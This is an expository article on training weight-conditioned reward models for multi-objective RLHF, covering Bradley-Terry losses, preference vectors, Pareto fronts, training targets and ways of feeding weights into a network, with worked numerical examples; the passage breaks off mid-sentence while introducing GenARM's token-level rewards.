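# Training weight-conditioned reward models to generalise across nearby preference vectors

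## Reward models, preference weights and anchors

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A weight-conditioned reward model also takes a short list of weights that set how much each objective counts, for instance 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. A single network can then score the same response differently for different users. Users may ask for weights that were not used in training, and the scores should be accurate for those weights too.

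Most of the relevant experiments use policies that take the preference weights as input, and only a few use reward models. A policy writes text and a reward model grades it, so a finding about one is at best a good hint about the other.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People can usually say which of two responses they prefer, and find it much harder to put a number on either. Reward models therefore learn from pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe: take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

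P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, and σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Predictions depend only on the margin, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

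The loss for one comparison is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is about 0.05 when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly (margin 3) and about 3.05 when it is equally confident but wrong (margin −3). Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

### Why one score is not enough

The recipe assumes there is one ranking to learn. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers build two separate sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so these models were ranking most of the pairs backwards.

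Part of that could come from the data, because the two sets contained different conversations. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators instead ranked the same two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict even within a single pair. In the paper's worked example, one response ranks higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

The obvious fix, pooling the comparisons and training one ordinary reward model on all of them, gave uneven results in Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They tested 54 small reward models, some trained on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The harmlessness-only models were right on 99% of XSTest comparisons where refusing was correct and on 6% of those where answering was correct. The mixed models nearly matched the helpfulness-only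 models on the hard part of AlpacaEval, an ordinary helpfulness test (94% against 96%), but scored far below the harmlessness-only models on a set of comparisons built to punish answers that only look helpful (21% against 74%). The mixed models' scores also clustered closer to zero, so their margins were weaker even where the ranking was right.

These were small networks, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and their size may partly explain the result. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled both kinds of comparison better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. But size cannot remove the underlying problem. When helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses, a single score still ranks the same one first for every user.

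### Preference vectors and the Pareto front

The alternative is to make the trade-off explicit with a preference vector, or weight vector, which is a list of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle.

Linear scalarisation uses the vector to turn several rewards into one, by taking their weighted sum:

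r(x, y; w) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ rₙ(x, y).

In an invented example, someone asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Response A names the products and explains the reaction, and scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Response B warns against mixing cleaners at all and leaves out the details, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A totals 2.6 and B totals 1.6, so A wins by a margin of 1. With equal weights, the same scores give A 2.0 and B 2.5, so B wins.

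Trained policies show shifts of this kind. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a policy trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 flatly refused a request for sexually explicit writing, while one trained at 0.5 declined the explicit part but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

Neither A nor B is better on every objective. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates. A and B are both on the front, but a third response with scores (0.5, 0.8) would not be, because A scores higher on both objectives. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a study of policies, relate the front to scalarisation, noting that any outcome that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive lies on it. If a weight is zero,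 the maximiser may be off the front, because another outcome could match it on the other objectives and score higher on the one with zero weight.

However, a response can be on the front without coming first under any preference vector. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which is also about policies, stresses that fixed linear weights cannot reach the parts of a front that bend inwards. In the example above, a response D with scores (1.8, 2.2) is on the front because neither A nor B beats it on both objectives, but no preference vector puts it first. At weights (0.6, 0.4), where A and B tie at 2.2, D gets 1.96, and at every other vector it trails the winner by a similar or larger margin. Some users might well like D best, but a linearly scalarised reward will never rank it first. Most of the work on preference vectors accepts this limit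 for the sake of simplicity.

### One model for many vectors

A weight-conditioned reward model is a single network r(x, y, w) that takes the prompt x, the response y and the preference vector w, and returns a score meant for that vector. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but the margin r(x, A, w) − r(x, B, w) depends on w and may change sign as w changes.

The simplest alternative is to train a separate model for each fixed weight vector w. The number of models grows quickly with the number of objectives. Spacing the weights 0.1 apart gives 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five (a simple count, not a published figure). Even then, no model is trained for vectors between these points, such as (0.73, 0.27). For policies, Lee and colleagues estimate that training their single conditioned model takes about a tenth of the resources needed to train one policy per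 preference.

Conditioning a reward model on an extra input is not new. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, trained one reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons from fields as different as poetry and coding, and put a written instruction in front of the text to specify which kind of preference to apply. These instructions are labels, with none halfway between poetry and code, so generalising to nearby conditions only becomes a question when the conditions are numeric weights. This is the case for PARM, a weight-conditioned reward model that Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, use to steer the text of a frozen language model.

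*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes who needs the in-between vectors, again for policies rather than reward models. A provider may serve many users whose priorities differ. A developer may want one model for an application but be unable to name suitable weights before seeing how the resulting models behave. Users have the same difficulty. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might reasonably ask for (0.75, 0.25) and then find that the policy does not behave as they intended.

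Kim and colleagues respond by keeping a small, well-chosen set of policies for people to compare. The example also supports making a reward model accurate across a region of the simplex. A person who starts with a weight of 0.75, dislikes the result and tries 0.70 needs both sets of scores to be right, and the difference between them to reflect the change in weight.

### Anchors, neighbours and two training aims

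An anchor is a preference vector at which developers deliberately train the model and expect it to be accurate. It might be a product's default setting, or a vector for which they have paid for human comparisons. A neighbouring vector is one within a stated small distance ε of an anchor. The usual measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the weights:

‖w − a‖₁ = |w₁ − a₁| + |w₂ − a₂| + … + |wₙ − aₙ| ≤ ε.

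An anchor's region is the set of all weight vectors within L1 distance ε of it. Because the weights sum to one, any weight added to one objective must be taken from the others, so the L1 distance between two vectors is twice the total weight moved. With ε = 0.1, the region around the anchor (0.7, 0.3) covers helpfulness weights from 0.65 to 0.75.

However, an ε that is harmless in the middle of the simplex can be too large near its edge, where the same L1 distance can be a much larger relative change in a small weight. Kim and colleagues point out that on an evenly spaced grid, the nearest point to (0.95, 0.05) may be (0.9, 0.1). The L1 distance between them is only 0.1, but the second objective's weight doubles.

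Now write ℓ(θ; w) for the average comparison loss of a network with parameters θ at the vector w. One possible aim is to do well on a finite list of anchors a₁, …, aₖ:

minimise ℓ(θ; a₁) + ℓ(θ; a₂) + … + ℓ(θ; aₖ).

The other is to do well on average over a probability distribution p on the simplex:

minimise E[ ℓ(θ; w) ], with w drawn from p.

If p gives every anchor the same probability and all other weight vectors zero, the expected loss equals the anchor sum up to a constant factor. The remaining choice is how widely to spread p. It can cover the whole simplex, often using a Dirichlet distribution (a family of distributions over the simplex), or concentrate around the anchors.

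The anchor sum has no term that penalises errors at weights between the anchors. In another invented example, an extreme one, a network trained on the anchors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) learns to score responses as at the first anchor whenever helpfulness has more than half the weight, and as at the second otherwise. Its loss at both anchors can be as low as any network's. Yet at (0.55, 0.45) it still prefers response A from the cleaning example by a margin of 1, although the weighted sum there favours B by 0.25.

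The preference vector w must enter the expected loss both as an input to the network and in the target. If only the input varies with w, the loss trains the network to ignore w. If only the target varies, the network receives the same pair of responses with contradictory labels, and the best it can learn is a compromise that isn't fitted to any particular w.

The target can incorporate w in more than one way. Lin and colleagues keep a separate set of labels for each objective, compute a comparison loss on each set, and sum the losses, weighted by w. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attach w to each comparison, so a record holds two stretches of behaviour, a weight vector, and a label for which stretch is better under that vector. They experiment on control tasks such as driving and energy storage rather than language, and a scripted teacher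 supplies the labels. Their reward model also outputs one reward per objective and applies w only afterwards, inside the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Hypervolume and mean inner product

Two measures recur in the experiments, both based on outcomes. A system's outcomes are the average rewards its responses earn on each objective when it runs at a given preference vector.

Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a reference point. With the reference point (0, 0), the outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 4) span rectangles of area 3 and 4, which overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 6. Adding the outcome (1.8, 2.2) raises it to 6.96, even though that outcome doesn't score highest under any linear weighting. Moving the reference point changes all these figures, which makes hypervolumes from different set-ups hard to compare.

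Mean inner product measures how well the outcomes match the preference vectors that produced them. For each vector, it sums the rewards on all objectives, weighted by that vector, and then averages these sums over the vectors tested. If (0.8, 0.2) leads to (3, 1) and (0.2, 0.8) leads to (1, 4), the inner products are 2.6 and 3.4 and the mean is 3.0. If the system swaps the two outcomes, the mean drops to 1.5, but the hypervolume stays at 6 because it does not depend on which vector produced which outcome.

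Hypervolume and mean inner product can also rank methods differently in practice. On a test that trades helpfulness against harmlessness, Lin and colleagues compared GenARM, which steers a frozen policy with one reward model per objective, and MOD, which blends the outputs of one fine-tuned policy per objective. GenARM had a higher hypervolume (99.3 against 90.0) but a much lower mean inner product (0.80 against 2.15). Both metrics are computed from the final text, so they test a reward model's margins only indirectly, even when that model steers generation.

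## What the model must learn, and how it changes between neighbouring vectors

A reward model can handle every preference vector without seeing any in training if it has a separate output for each objective and the weights enter only at the end, as multipliers. The score at w is then a linear scalarisation of the outputs, and changing w changes nothing inside the network. For a user who asks for (0.73, 0.27), the score is 0.73 times the first output plus 0.27 times the second.

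Errors in the separate rewards carry over to the weighted sum, but the weights cannot magnify them. If every reward is within e of its true value, so is the weighted sum, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can be off by up to 2e. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so the predicted preference probability can be off by at most e/2. This bound is simple algebra, not a published result, but *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the same steepness argument to show that a reward model with small errors on single responses also predicts comparisons well.

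### One output per objective

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, built a reward model of this kind for a method they call directional preference alignment. They fitted it to ratings of single responses rather than to comparisons. One of their datasets, HelpSteer, has human scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes for about 37,000 responses. Their weight vectors lie on the unit sphere rather than the simplex, so the squares of the weights sum to one and a weight can be negative. The vector (0.8, −0.6), for example, rewards helpfulness and penalises length. They train a policy with this reward model and give the weights only to the policy, as numbers in its prompt.

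Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended the design to 19 objectives with ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained one linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. They thought fixed weights "too rigid", since safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to harm and very little in a maths problem, so they added a small gating network that reads the prompt and outputs non-negative weights summing to one. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen part. A developer could replace the gating network's output with a user's weights, and the weighted sum would still be exact.

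Newer systems still use the pattern. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026) grades research questions by adding up the outputs of several small heads on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model. The heads need only 300 megabytes of memory. *ReAlign* (2026) reorders recommendations using one head per objective and importance weights that the operator sets by hand.

A developer who has labels for every objective and needs only a weighted sum should probably start with this design. It uses little compute, and a network that takes w as an input can at best match it on that task.

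What counts as "exact" depends on the units, though. Doubling the scale of the harmlessness reward has the same effect on rankings as doubling its weight relative to helpfulness. In the household-cleaner example, this would move the tie between A and B from a helpfulness weight of 0.6 to 0.75. Objectives can also overlap. Most of ArmoRM's rewards rose with response length, so any non-negative weighting would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity reward from each of the others, chosen so that the correlation disappears on a reference dataset.

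### Where separate outputs fall short

Lin and colleagues argue that reward models trained separately, as in GenARM, can conflict when added together. On the safety test described earlier, PARM reached a mean inner product of 2.59 against GenARM's 0.80, and its hypervolume was 14% higher. Conflict alone can't explain this large gap, because when two accurate rewards favour different responses, their weighted sum still ranks the responses correctly. Errors and mismatched scales are more likely causes, especially when the rewards steer a text token by token. The gap may also reflect differences in training, since Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes over the data and GenARM for one, and adapted the two networks differently.

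A weighted sum may also be the wrong rule. Someone who wants to maximise the lower of the two scores would choose response D from the earlier example, with scores (1.8, 2.2), which no preference vector ranks first. Separate outputs still work if the rule is known, because a program can take the minimum as easily as the sum, but not if the only evidence of the rule is people's overall judgements. For policies, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* instead adjusts the weights during training.

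The remaining case is a network that takes w as an input and processes it together with the text. A developer might choose this because the comparisons are overall judgements made under stated weights, with no labels for single objectives. The score then need not be linear in w, and its value at (0.73, 0.27) depends on what the network learned from other vectors.

The weighted sum of rewards is exact by construction, but policies have no equivalent formula because two texts cannot be added together. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave one policy a separate output head for each objective and varied the weights on the heads after training. On maths problems, this produced a smooth trade-off between accuracy and engagement. The result is encouraging for policies, but it is an observation about particular models, not a guarantee.

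### Three targets for one pair

A network that takes w as an input needs a training target at each w, and at least three targets are reasonable. For a new pair of responses, E and F, let pᵢ be the probability that a person prefers E when judging objective i alone, and let mᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) be the corresponding Bradley-Terry margin.

The weighted-margin target adds up the margins and then converts the total into a probability:

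σ( M(w) ), where M(w) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

This is the answer that a model with separate Bradley-Terry outputs gives. The averaged-probability target converts first and averages afterwards:

p̄(w) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The hard-label target keeps only the winner: E if M(w) is positive, F if it is negative.

Developers can end up with averaged probabilities without choosing them. Suppose a network gives E a probability q at w, and training minimises the sum of the per-objective comparison losses, each multiplied by its weight. The expected loss on this pair is

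−Σ wᵢ [ pᵢ log q + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − q) ] = −[ p̄ log q + (1 − p̄) log(1 − q) ],

because the weights sum to one. The minimum is at q = p̄. The gradient leads to the same place. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, work with policies trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the comparison loss to the policy's own probabilities. They show that one objective's expected gradient is q − pᵢ times a direction that all the objectives share. Weight these gradients and add them, and the total is zero exactly when q equals p̄.

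The derivation assumes that every pair has a label for every objective. In Bai and colleagues' data, a pair from the helpfulness set has no harmlessness label. Multiplying its loss by w₁ changes how much the pair counts in training, but the best probability for that pair is p₁ at every w. Training therefore doesn't teach a flexible enough network to change its prediction for that pair as w changes.

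Now suppose that 90% of people prefer E on helpfulness and 20% prefer it on harmlessness (invented figures). The margins are 2.20 and −1.39, and the targets are as follows.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted margin, as a probability for E | Averaged probability for E | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | F |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.41 | F |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.48 | E |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | E |
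| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.76 | E |

The weighted margin crosses zero at a helpfulness weight of 1.386 / (2.197 + 1.386), or about 0.387. The averaged probability crosses one half where 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5, at about 0.429. Between those weights the two targets favour different responses, so two developers with the same data and the same w = 0.4 could train models that rank the responses in opposite orders. Because each pair in the safety data has both labels, PARM's loss trains towards averaged probabilities, while GenARM adds up margins. This difference in targets may account for some of the gap between their results.

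Both rules are also used to combine forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes linear pooling, a weighted average of probabilities, and logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that logarithmic pooling averages log odds, as the weighted margin does. In its example, logarithmic pooling combines forecasts of 0.1% and 50% into about 3%, while a plain average would give about 25%.

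*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that logarithmic pooling typically performs better than linear pooling on real forecasts. This is weak evidence for reward models, because forecasters all estimate the same event and the weights express how much to trust each of them. Helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities, so the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling depends on what the user means by the weights.

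The weighted margin is the natural choice if the weights are meant to let a strong preference on one objective outweigh a mild one on another. At equal weights, raising the share who find E more helpful from 90% to 99.9% moves the weighted-margin target from 0.60 to 0.94, but moves the averaged probability only from 0.55 to 0.60.

That responsiveness has a drawback, because it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell 99% from 99.9%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses a related weakness in Bradley-Terry models, which infer how option i compares with option j from how each compares with a third option, k. In its example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. If a model learned the first figure as 99.99%, the paper's formula would have i beating j 99.5% of the time, but if it learned 98.01%, the result would be about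 50%.

Averaged probabilities instead describe a crowd in which a share wᵢ of the people judge only by objective i, and each person's choice counts once, however strongly they feel. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model trained on such a crowd's choices, without seeing who judged by which objective, ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule orders options by their average chance of beating the others, and its ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. In their example, most students using a college-admissions chatbot would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income families, while a few need the information badly. The fitted reward favours leaving the information out, even though including it gives higher average utility.

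They also tested reward models directly, on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. Given a jailbreak prompt (one written to trick a model into a harmful answer), a reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a helpfulness-only model and 4% for a harmlessness-only model. The combined model had learned a single compromise between the two objectives, with a weighting that nobody had chosen. Giving the network w as an input lets the compromise vary, but training on the weighted sum of losses still averages over the objectives at each w.

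### How far a margin can move

Neighbouring vectors should get similar scores, and for the weighted margin there is a simple limit on how different they can be. Let S be the spread of a pair's per-objective margins, the largest minus the smallest. For two preference vectors w and w′,

M(w) − M(w′) = Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ) mᵢ = Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)(mᵢ − c)

for any constant c, because both sets of weights sum to one and the c terms cancel. Choose c halfway between the largest and smallest margins. No mᵢ is then more than S/2 away from c, which gives

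|M(w) − M(w′)| ≤ ½ ‖w − w′‖₁ · S.

The bound holds because half the L1 distance is the total weight moved, and moving one unit of weight from one objective to another changes the margin by at most S. It is always an equality with two objectives, and with more it is an equality when all the moved weight goes from the objective with the lowest margin to the one with the highest. This argument relies on the weights having a fixed sum, so it does not apply to the unit vectors of directional preference alignment.

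For E and F the spread is 3.58, so the weighted margin can change by at most 0.18 within an L1 distance of 0.1. At equal weights the margin is 0.41, so E still ranks above F at every weight vector within that distance. At a helpfulness weight of 0.4 the margin is only 0.05, and a small change in the weights can reverse the ranking.

### Which labels flip

The same inequality limits which hard labels can change near an anchor a. A pair can flip within distance ε only if |M(a)| ≤ ½εS, meaning its margin at the anchor is small compared with its spread. Only conflicting pairs, where at least two objectives favour different responses, can flip anywhere on the simplex. If all of a pair's margins have the same sign, every weighted sum of them has that sign too.

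Conflicting pairs seem to be common. When Vu and colleagues used their method to select pairs for labelling, 50–60% of the selected pairs were conflicting on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF (two objectives), 29–44% on UltraFeedback (four) and 58–80% on HelpSteer (five). Their method tends to select such pairs, and reward models stood in for human annotators, so these figures could be well above the rate in an ordinary dataset.

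Few of those pairs will flip between close neighbours. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all pairs conflict and their switching points are spread evenly over helpfulness weights from 0 to 1. Moving the weight by 0.05 then changes the hard label on 5% of the conflicting pairs, or 2.5% of all pairs. A model that keeps the anchor's ranking of a flipped pair also loses little weighted score, at most ½εS, although an accuracy test counts the error in full.

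Unlike the hard label, the soft targets change continuously with the weights. The averaged probability moves by at most half the L1 distance between the weight vectors, whatever the margins, because probabilities differ by at most one. The weighted-margin target can change faster. If a pair has margins of +10 for helpfulness and −10 for the other objective, moving the helpfulness weight from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the weighted-margin target from 0.50 to 0.73 and the averaged probability from 0.50 to 0.55, while the hard label goes from a tie to a certain win. If all the margins are multiplied by a large enough number, the weighted-margin target effectively becomes the hard label.

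When a program computes the weighted score and records only the winner, the label for each conflicting pair flips abruptly as w changes. A network trained on these hard labels has to learn a sharp change at a different place in w for each pair. It also has no correct margin to learn, since the loss on a hard label keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the network towards high confidence on both sides of the flip. Labels from people need not cause these problems. If annotators at w choose E with probability σ(M(w)), their answers average out to the weighted-margin target, even though each answer is only E or F.

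Hard labels also discard the size of the difference between two responses. Wang and colleagues point out in the ArmoRM paper that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. *OPTune* (2024) raises the same problem in policy training and proposes putting the reward gap back into the loss. In another policy study, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO did worse when the policy's own uncertain preferences were rounded to a winner and a loser. Neither policy study tested a weight-conditioned reward model. Still, such a model needs the lost information near a switching point, where a margin of 0.05 and a margin of 5 should lead to very different expectations about neighbouring vectors.

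Deleting conflicting pairs as noise would be a serious mistake for a weight-conditioned model. Under hard labels, a pair without conflict has the same label at every w, so the network can't learn anything about the weights from it. Policy experiments also give some support for keeping conflicting pairs. When Vu and colleagues excluded them from selection and used the same labelling budget on other pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They trained the policies with equal weights on the objectives, so the result shows that conflicting pairs are useful in general, but not how much they help a model follow w.

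### When preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry

All of this assumes that the per-objective probabilities come from scores, but real preferences may not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways they violate the Bradley-Terry model. People's choices can be cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A), and annotators can want different things. It also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the hidden types of annotator. Developers who want labels under particular weights therefore have to record the weights when they collect the labels.

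Averaging probabilities can cause a misfit even when each objective fits perfectly on its own. For example, F might beat a third response, G, at the same rates as E beats F, which are 90% on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. Bradley-Terry margins add up, so E would beat G 98.8% of the time on helpfulness and 5.9% of the time on harmlessness. At equal weights, the averaged probabilities are 0.55 for E over F, 0.55 for F over G and 0.52 for E over G. A model that gives each response one score cannot reproduce all three, because the first two imply 0.60 for E over G. Using the weighted margin avoids this problem, since a weighted sum of scores is itself a score.

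The network has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which pairs it is trained on. If training includes only E against F and F against G, the fitted margin between E and F is 0.20. Adding an equal number of comparisons between E and G lowers it to 0.10, even though the preferences and the weights are unchanged. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that whenever preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting reward depends on how often each response appears in the data. The fit does preserve each response's average chance of beating the responses sampled in training.

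They also show how averaging can produce a cycle. Three people score three responses (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), where each bracket lists the three people's scores for one response. Each person has a consistent ranking, yet two out of three prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the people become three equally weighted objectives and their scores become Bradley-Terry rewards, each response still beats the next in the cycle, but only 52.7% of the time. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. Under the weighted margin, the three responses tie, since each response's scores add up to 15.

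Developers may use different training responses at neighbouring vectors. If a policy conditioned on w writes the responses, for example, those at (0.7, 0.3) will differ from those at (0.6, 0.4). A change in the fitted reward between the two vectors will then mix the effect of the weights with the effect of the new comparisons. Using the same pairs at every vector removes this confound, though the fitted reward may still be an incorrect compromise between those comparisons.

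Another option is to give every pair equal weight, however often it appears in the data. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks language models, first estimates the log odds for every pair of models and then finds the Bradley-Terry scores closest to those estimates, weighting all pairs equally. This works for a fixed list of models but is much harder for written responses, because new ones keep appearing and most pairs are never compared.

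Forcing a choice on every pair may also be a mistake. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the expert call two options incomparable when the objectives conflict. In their model, the score for that answer grows with the standard deviation of the per-objective differences. With two objectives, this standard deviation is half the spread S, so the pairs experts are most likely to call incomparable also have the weighted margins that change fastest with the weights. But the extra answer makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model with sensible behaviour in the extreme cases has a loss that is convex in those differences, so training may settle on a poor solution. Their work is theoretical and concerns sequences of actions, not text.

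Munos and colleagues replace single-response scores with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. With enough data, it can therefore match any set of pairwise preferences, including cyclic ones, and how the pairs were sampled hardly matters. A version that also takes w as an input could match the averaged-probability target on every pair. But it would not score a response on its own, so training a policy with it would require choosing another response to compare with each one.

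## How the weight vector enters the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A preference vector is only two or three numbers and isn't text, so developers have to choose how to feed it in. They can write it into the prompt, use it to change the network's parameters, or use it to rescale the features inside the network. All three methods can fit the vectors covered in training, but they differ on other vectors because each builds in a different assumption about which vectors are close together.

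### Weights in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the weights out in words. Lee and colleagues begin their policy's prompt with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", then describe each objective and tell the model to follow the weights. The network stays the same, and a user changes the trade-off by editing the sentence. *One Model for All* (2026) uses a shorter prefix for its policy, with a tag for each reward followed by its weight. Both systems are policies, but a developer could put the same prefix before the text that a reward model scores.

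The numbers mean different things in the two systems. Lee and colleagues reward their policy with the weighted sum, so 0.8 is a weight. *One Model for All* trains its policy to minimise the squared error between the rewards and the preference vector, so 0.8 is more like a target. On its own, that error would penalise a response that beat its target on every objective. Developers who reuse a prefix therefore need to know whether the numbers in their training labels are weights or targets.

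When weights are written as text, the network relies on what it already learned about numbers. "70%" and "71%" are different strings, and nothing in the architecture forces them to produce similar scores. Pretraining on text full of percentages probably helps, but a developer should check. One test is to score the same pair of responses at 69%, 70% and 71% and see whether the margin between the two scores changes in small, even steps. Another is to write the same vector as "70%" and as "0.7", which should give the same margin.

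Passing the weights in as raw numbers avoids the problem if the network can accept them. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (*COS-DPO*, 2025) built a small network for ranking web search results and added the weights to each document's numeric features. A ranking model scores items, so it is closer to a reward model than a policy is. With five objectives, the network reached a hypervolume of 0.00204 over 11 preference vectors, compared with 0.00165 for 11 specialist models that each serve one fixed vector. It also had about one eleventh as many parameters as the specialists combined.

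Ren and colleagues considered this direct approach generally infeasible for language models, which take tokens as input. Their alternative, Hyper Prompt Tuning, puts eight "virtual tokens" in front of the prompt. These are trainable lists of numbers that correspond to no actual words. Small networks turn w into a grid of multipliers, which rescale the virtual tokens entry by entry. A small change in w then makes a small change in the prefix, which is not guaranteed when the weights are written in the prompt as percentages. But the small networks are non-linear, so the prefix may change faster over some ranges of weights than others.

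### A policy that is also a reward model

Ren and colleagues train their language models with DPO, which has a useful by-product, because the policy's own probabilities define a reward:

r(x, y; w) = β log [ p(y | x, w) / p₀(y | x) ].

Here p₀ is the model before fine-tuning, p is the fine-tuned policy, and β is a constant. The full formula has another term that depends on the prompt and the weights but not on the response, so it cancels in every margin. A response scores well if fine-tuning made it more likely. A DPO policy that takes w as an input is therefore also a weight-conditioned reward model. It is called implicit because no part of the network outputs the score directly.

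At each training step, Ren and colleagues draw the weight vector w from a Dirichlet distribution, compute one comparison loss per objective, and minimise the weighted sum. They expect the resulting model to be Pareto optimal at every w only if the network has enough capacity and the Pareto front is smooth and convex.

Their language-model experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They measured hypervolume on the comparison losses rather than on the rewards of generated text, so the result reflects the implicit reward model fairly directly. With GPT-2, the single conditioned model scored 0.194, against 0.177 for the specialists, and took about a tenth of the training time. With the larger Alpaca-7B, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.1689 and 0.1687.

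These hypervolumes are less impressive than they look, because a model that gives every pair a margin of zero would already have a hypervolume of about 0.166. Such a model has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, on both objectives, and the paper's reference point is (1.1, 1.1). This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes the reported losses use natural logarithms, as the DPO formula does. By this comparison, the conditioned Alpaca-7B model barely improves on the zero-margin model. Its rankings may be better than its hypervolume suggests, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

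Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, tested the implicit rewards of an image generator conditioned on a list of outcomes, such as "win" on aesthetic quality and "tie" on matching the prompt, rather than on a weight vector. The single conditioned model's implicit reward correctly predicted human choices between images 58.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a specialist model.

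A conditioned policy can produce good outputs and still work poorly as a reward model when its implicit reward is read under only one condition. On aesthetic comparisons, the implicit reward was right 50.8% of the time under the "win" condition and 53.3% under the "lose" condition, both close to chance. Combining the two raised accuracy to 66.2%. The same model's images beat the original generator's on an automatic aesthetic measure about 92% of the time.

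Jang and colleagues also trained one version only on pairs where the measures disagreed, so "win" on every measure at once never appeared in training. When given that condition, the model still produced images that won 77.0% of comparisons with the original generator, averaged over six automatic measures. This shows that the model can combine familiar settings in a new way, but it does not test a value between two trained ones, as a new preference vector would.

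### Scoring one token at a time

An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, but steering a language model while it writes requires a score for each possible next token. Ordinary reward models often score unfinished text inaccurately, and completing the response for every possible token is slow.

*GenARM* (2024) addresses this with an autoregressive reward model, which is itself a language model. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the reward is the log-probability that this model gives to the response, added up token by token:

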